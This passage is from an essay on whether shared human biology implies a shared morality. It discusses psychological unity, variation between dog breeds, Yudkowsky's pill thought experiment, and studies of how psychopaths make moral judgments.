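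Third, rare types can persist within one sex if being rare is an advantage. Tooby and Cosmides described a species of moth that is either brown or green. Birds learn to look for the more common colour, so moths of the rarer colour survive better until they become common. Another commenter, Razib Khan, suspected that human personalities include many such rare types, which do well only while most people are different.

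Tooby and Cosmides thought a complex type couldn't depend on many genes that only some people have, because reproduction would scramble them. But everyone could carry the instructions for both types, with a single gene or an early experience selecting one. To show that a personality type is a strategy of this kind, they required evidence that:

- a whole set of traits varies together, rather than one trait varying in amount;
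- the traits fit together in a way that helps with a particular problem, as aggression goes with strength;
- the strategy pays less as more people adopt it, and the resulting balance matches the proportions we actually find.

In 1990, they knew of no personality trait that had met all three requirements.

The fourth difference comes from experience. A child who grows up amid violence may need different habits from one who grows up in peace, and Tooby and Cosmides suggested that the way a child is treated early in life permanently sets some mental mechanisms. On their account, two people born with the same mechanisms can develop lasting differences because they had different childhoods.

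### One design, two goals

The something maximizers in a reader's comment on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* are an extreme case of this possibility. The two machines were identical until one was given a paperclip and the other a pencil, and each then made more of what it had been given. Telling the paperclip machine that it would have made pencils if its owner had handed it one would not stop it from making paperclips.

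The reader thought people might rank values the way these machines do. Nearly everyone values both life and honour, but people from different cultures disagree about whether it is better to die with honour or live in disgrace. If upbringing permanently fixes that ranking, shared biology won't give people the same moral standard.

Another reader expected cultural differences to disappear once people learned about the cultures they could have grown up in. This is plausible for people who have never thought about where their values came from. But a third reader doubted that a person raised in a radically different culture would have been the same person. Learning that a different upbringing would have given me different values needn't make me give up the ones I have.

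Identical minds can have conflicting aims, even without any differences in upbringing. A later commenter pointed out that everyone could run the same program and still be selfish, because "me" refers to a different person in each case. If Anna and Bob both follow the rule "get the last seat in the lifeboat for me", they can't both get what they want. Whether they share a standard depends on what each would want everyone to do. Anna might want everyone to draw lots, or to give the seat to Anna.

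People who share the same emotions can also apply them differently. A reader called Roko argued that evolution gave humans common "yuck" and "yum" reactions, but only to situations our ancestors often faced. He thought abortion wasn't one of those situations, so people have to compare it with something familiar. Someone who compares it with helping a member of the tribe will accept it, while someone who compares it with killing a baby will condemn it. He saw no reason to expect moral unity beyond the shared reactions.

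Yudkowsky asked how much of this disagreement would remain if both people knew everything that goes on inside a fetus, and why people with the same reactions would direct them at different things. He added that many hunter-gatherers practised infanticide, so even the comparison with killing a baby doesn't settle the matter. Better knowledge might indeed show that one comparison fits much better than the other. But a fetus may resemble a baby in only some ways, and two people who knew all these facts could still care about different ones.

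The argument for unity also applies only to complex adaptations. The philosopher David J. Buller summarizes evolutionary psychology as the view that the mind contains "hundreds or thousands" of specialized, genetically specified devices. Even if this is right and some of those devices produce moral feelings, a person's moral standard could still be something the devices help him learn, just as an inborn ability to learn language doesn't determine whether a child speaks Finnish or Tamil.

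### Collies and basset hounds

*The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (Sotala, 2010) argued that small genetic changes can matter more than Yudkowsky's readers supposed. Sotala was summarizing *The 10,000 Year Explosion* by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They accept that humans have probably not had time to develop new complex adaptations since leaving Africa, but they think minor changes can spread quickly and have large effects.

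Their best examples are dogs. Most modern breeds are at most a couple of centuries old, yet a border collie learns a new command after about five repetitions, while a basset hound needs 80 to 100. A Russian scientist bred friendly foxes from wild ones in forty years. Breeders changed these animals' behaviour a great deal by adjusting what they already had, without giving them a new mental organ.

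Dog breeds also show that groups can differ greatly even when most genetic variation lies within them. Sotala reported that 70 per cent of the genetic variation in dogs lies within breeds, yet Great Danes and Chihuahuas are obviously different. Many small differences can add up if they act in the same direction, as when most of a Great Dane's genes for height favour growth. This weakens the argument for human similarity based on figures noted by Tooby and Cosmides, that about 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within local groups and only 7 per cent between races.

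This doesn't show that human populations have different moral standards. Selection by breeders is far more deliberate than anything people have gone through. The book's firmest human examples are physical, such as the ability to digest milk as an adult, which was absent from central and northern Europe 7,000 to 8,000 years ago and which about 80 per cent of people there now have. Its claims about temperament rest largely on guesses about which traits would once have been useful. Even if populations did differ in average temperament, it wouldn't follow that they would accept different moral standards after full reflection.

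One reader replied that everybody already knew humans weren't identical, and rightly asked how much variation would be a problem, and for which claim. Minor variation is no problem for the claim that humans share complex mental machinery, which is why Sotala could accept most of that claim. But it may be a serious problem for the unity claim, because people could have the same machinery at different settings and so reach different standards.

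Another reader defended psychological unity with an example from Orwell's *1984*. If the people of Oceania and Eastasia despise each other, both are showing the same human habit of dividing the world into "us" and "them". The example does show psychological unity, but it also shows that two peoples can share a habit of mind and still want to destroy each other.

One reader in the discussion thought that people with Asperger's syndrome, a diagnosis that doctors now treat as part of autism, were more inclined to judge acts by their consequences. He quoted a paper reporting that people blame accidental harm more, and failed attempts to harm less, when magnetic pulses disrupt a brain region involved in thinking about other minds. The paper compared this with the judgments of people with Asperger's syndrome. Another reader suggested that such people are drawn to consistent systems in general,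 and might have followed Kant or a medieval theologian in a different century. If so, the same way of thinking can lead to opposite moral theories, depending on which ones are current. The first reader relied partly on people he had met, and the second offered a prediction without data, so this remains a suggestion to test.

### A pill for caring

Psychopathy is the hardest case for anyone who infers shared morality from shared biology. Psychologists use the word for a lasting pattern of traits that includes callousness, shallow emotions, manipulation of others and little remorse. Yudkowsky proposed that a psychopath shares our moral frame of reference if he would, when fully informed, choose to take a pill that ended his psychopathy.

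Suppose Ray feels nothing when other people suffer. We tell him every relevant fact, including what it is like to care about someone, and offer him the pill that would make him care. On Yudkowsky's account, idealizing a person includes the changes that person would approve by their own starting standards. If Ray wants to care, caring was already part of the standard he would reach. If he doesn't, his standard differs from ours. Yudkowsky allowed that some psychopaths might refuse, so the criterion is informative, because its result doesn't follow from the definition alone.

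We would have to know why Ray accepted. He might want to impress a parole board, or think he would live longer if he had friends. Someone who takes the pill for these reasons has shown only that he looks after himself. We could offer the pill in secret and promise him no benefit, but then it is hard to see why a man who cares about nobody else would accept.

Yudkowsky had said that he would take the pill himself if he learned that his ability to care about others was damaged. Roko made a similar objection to this, saying that Yudkowsky wanted the pill only because he already cared. Yudkowsky replied that he had said "damaged", not "missing", and was imagining his present self learning that he cares less than other humans do. He would take the pill because he values humanity and doesn't want to be "off in some lonely unoccupied volume of mindspace". He added that he would delay taking it if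 the damage was bound up with his work on artificial intelligence.

This reply answers Roko for people who care a little about others, but it gives no reason to expect that someone who cares about nobody would want the pill. Roko's objection doesn't undermine the test, because if only people with some concern for others would accept the pill, offering it would show which psychopaths have that concern.

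A reader named Zubon asked about the opposite pill, one that makes you care less about others. If you learned that your concern for others was damaged and overactive, and you wanted to stay close to the rest of humanity, you would seem to have the same reason to take it. Zubon also asked everyone who doesn't think they should be a bit more callous how likely it is that they have exactly the right amount of empathy now.

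Another reader told Yudkowsky that his ability to believe in a personal God was damaged compared with other humans', and asked whether he wanted a pill to fix it. An atheist can answer that the pill would make him believe something false, whereas a pill for caring wouldn't. But he also has to explain why caring too little is damage and caring too much isn't. If he answers that caring is good, he relies on a standard that Ray may not share, and the test was supposed to find out whether Ray shares it. If "damaged" means only "unusual", it applies to saints as well as psychopaths.

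Sebastian Hagen asked about people who care now but would choose to become psychopaths. One reader guessed that many would, if the social consequences were small. Another, who said his highest goal was his own happiness, found the question difficult. He decided that the resulting person wouldn't be him, and that he didn't much mind whether that person was happy. We can combine the two pills by supposing that Ray and Anna are both fully informed and that neither would gain anything.

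| | Anna refuses the pill that would stop her caring | Anna takes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ray takes the pill that would make him care** | Both approve of caring, which is evidence of a shared standard | Each prefers the other's condition, so neither standard is stable |
| **Ray refuses it** | Each approves of staying as they are, which is evidence of two standards | Both approve of not caring, which is evidence of a shared standard that most people would find appalling |

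Yudkowsky considered only what Ray would do and took for granted what Anna would do. The table also shows that a shared morality need not be humane. In the bottom right corner, Ray and Anna agree that neither of them should care about anyone.

### What psychopaths judge to be wrong

In 1995, the British psychologist James Blair gave ten psychopaths and ten other patients in high-security hospitals Turiel's questions, which test whether people distinguish moral rules from conventions. The other patients drew the usual distinction, but the psychopaths mostly didn't. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

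The psychopaths in Blair's study treated conventions as moral rules, saying that breaking them would be wrong even if someone in authority allowed it. Blair had expected them to treat moral rules as conventions. One explanation is that they were in secure hospitals and condemned every violation to look reformed, in the hope of being released.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues designed a study in 2012 to remove that incentive. They told 109 prisoners that other people had judged half of the listed acts to be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked the prisoners to identify those acts. Condemning everything would no longer help. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the others, although intelligence and some components of the psychopathy score did predict performance. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that psychopaths can't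 know what is morally wrong.

The new design removed the reason to lie that Blair's questions had given participants, but it made the results less useful for the unity claim. A prisoner can know which acts other people condemn without condemning them himself, just as an anthropologist who had studied Sparta could sort Spartan rules without accepting them. Blair's questions were closer to asking what the participants themselves thought.

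In 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders and found that their answers were much like those of other people. They summed this up by saying that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Jared Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found only weak links between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment. The average correlations were below 0.2, so differences in psychopathy accounted for less than 4 per cent (0.2²) of the variation in people's answers.

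This evidence counts against the common view that psychopaths have an alien moral code. If we compare people's standards by the verdicts they reach, many people with psychopathic traits may not be exceptions. They look more exceptional if we compare what they want. Ray may judge that fraud is wrong, and be glad of a rule that stops others from cheating him, but not want to follow it himself. The version of the unity claim that avoids moral words concerns the rules people would want *everyone* to follow, including themselves. We can't tell from Ray's verdicts alone whether he would want that after learning all the facts.

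### Defect or strategy

One argument for setting psychopaths aside is that something in them has broken. A commenter named Larry D'Anna thought empathy might vary by degree, like height or skin colour, and that people with none might be like albinos, whose genes for pigment don't work. On this view, psychopaths have the same design as everyone else, but with a fault in it.

In *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, Mealey (1995) proposed that psychopathy (she used the related word "sociopathy") might instead be a strategy that natural selection has kept in the population. Someone who cheats without remorse does well if nearly everyone else is trusting, but does badly once cheats are common and people are on their guard. Selection could therefore maintain a small number of cheats. Mealey distinguished these primary sociopaths from secondary ones, whose behaviour depends more on early experience.

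To see how this could work, suppose cooperators always earn 3 points. A cheat earns 5 points when cheats are extremely rare, and loses 0.4 for every percentage point of the population that cheats. If *x* is the percentage of cheats, the two do equally well when

5 − 0.4*x* = 3, so *x* = 5.

If cheats leave more offspring than other people only while they make up less than 5 per cent of the population, their share will rise when it is below that level and fall when it is above. The figure is invented, but the example shows how natural selection could keep a minority of cheats indefinitely without any of them having a biological malfunction.

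Mealey's proposal met strong criticism. Crusio (1995), in *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, called her evolutionary reasoning logically flawed and thought she had read too much into the genetic evidence. Crusio (2004), in *The sociobiology of sociopathy*, argued that at least one other hypothesis explains her data equally well. *Putting cognition into sociopathy* (1995) objected that she used findings about chronic offenders as evidence about primary sociopaths, even though she had said that sociopaths might make up as few as 33 per cent of chronic offenders.

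The proposal has some support on the first two of Tooby and Cosmides's requirements, since callousness, charm and deceit do seem to fit together. The third is much harder to meet, and explaining why cheating might be advantageous isn't enough. Researchers would have to show that psychopaths leave fewer descendants as psychopathy becomes more common, and that the two types balance at about the proportion we find.

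If Mealey is right, we can't exclude psychopaths on the grounds that their minds failed to develop as evolution shaped them to. Even if she is wrong, it doesn't follow that we may exclude them. Virge, the reader who had raised the "no true Scotsman" objection, pointed out that minds also differ in sexual orientation, and that gay people aren't simply defective or badly informed. D'Anna answered that homosexuality is a defect in evolutionary terms, though not in moral terms. Virge replied that the evolutionary standard was irrelevant because they were discussing how people make moral judgments. Virge was right. Someone who chooses not to have children also fails by the standard of reproduction, but that gives us no reason to ignore her views on revenge.

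### When we may set someone aside

A better reason to exclude someone would be that they are impaired in an ability that idealization requires. Suppose we found that some people can't recognize fear in a face or remember what they have learned about other people's pain. Researchers could test for these problems without referring to right and wrong. If Ray failed the tests, we could say that he hadn't yet taken in all the facts, just as we would of someone who had slept through the film about pigs.

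The usual diagnosis of psychopathy doesn't provide such a reason. Clinicians generally score people on a checklist that includes lack of remorse, callousness and criminal behaviour. Someone who feels no guilt because he sincerely thinks he did nothing wrong may score higher as a result. If we then dismiss his moral opinions because of his score, we are counting his disagreement with our standard as part of the evidence that he is impaired. The score is also a number on a scale, so clinicians have to choose the cutoff that separates psychopaths from everyone else.

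We can catch this mistake by checking whether an exclusion also removes people who agree with us. Suppose 30 people in a sample of 1,000 have an impairment that was identified independently of their moral views. Twenty condemn cruelty and ten approve of it. A principled researcher excludes all 30. If she excludes only the ten who approve, she is using the filtered definition, on which dissenters don't count. And if five of the remaining 970 still approve of cruelty when fully informed, she has to count them against the unity claim instead of looking for something wrong with them.

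The impairment must also explain the dissent. If Ray can't recognize fear in faces, but other people with the same problem condemn cruelty as readily as anyone, his approval of cruelty probably has another cause. Researchers could train him to recognize fear and ask him again. If he changed his mind, that would be good evidence that the impairment had caused his approval. If he learned to recognize fear perfectly and still didn't mind causing it, they could no longer say he was missing information.

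A treatment that helps Ray see that a child is frightened is much like telling him a fact, but one that makes him care about her fear may give him a new value. If we allow the second kind of treatment for everyone who disagrees, we can make all humans converge on any standard we like. Yudkowsky guards against this with a test of whether Ray, once informed, would choose the treatment himself.

Even a principled exclusion changes the claim. If one person in a thousand has an impairment that justifies exclusion, the claim leaves out about eight million people. A defender can then say that all humans without that impairment share one morality, which is a substantial claim and may be true. To say that *all* humans share one, the defender would need evidence of what those eight million would think if they had the ability they lack.
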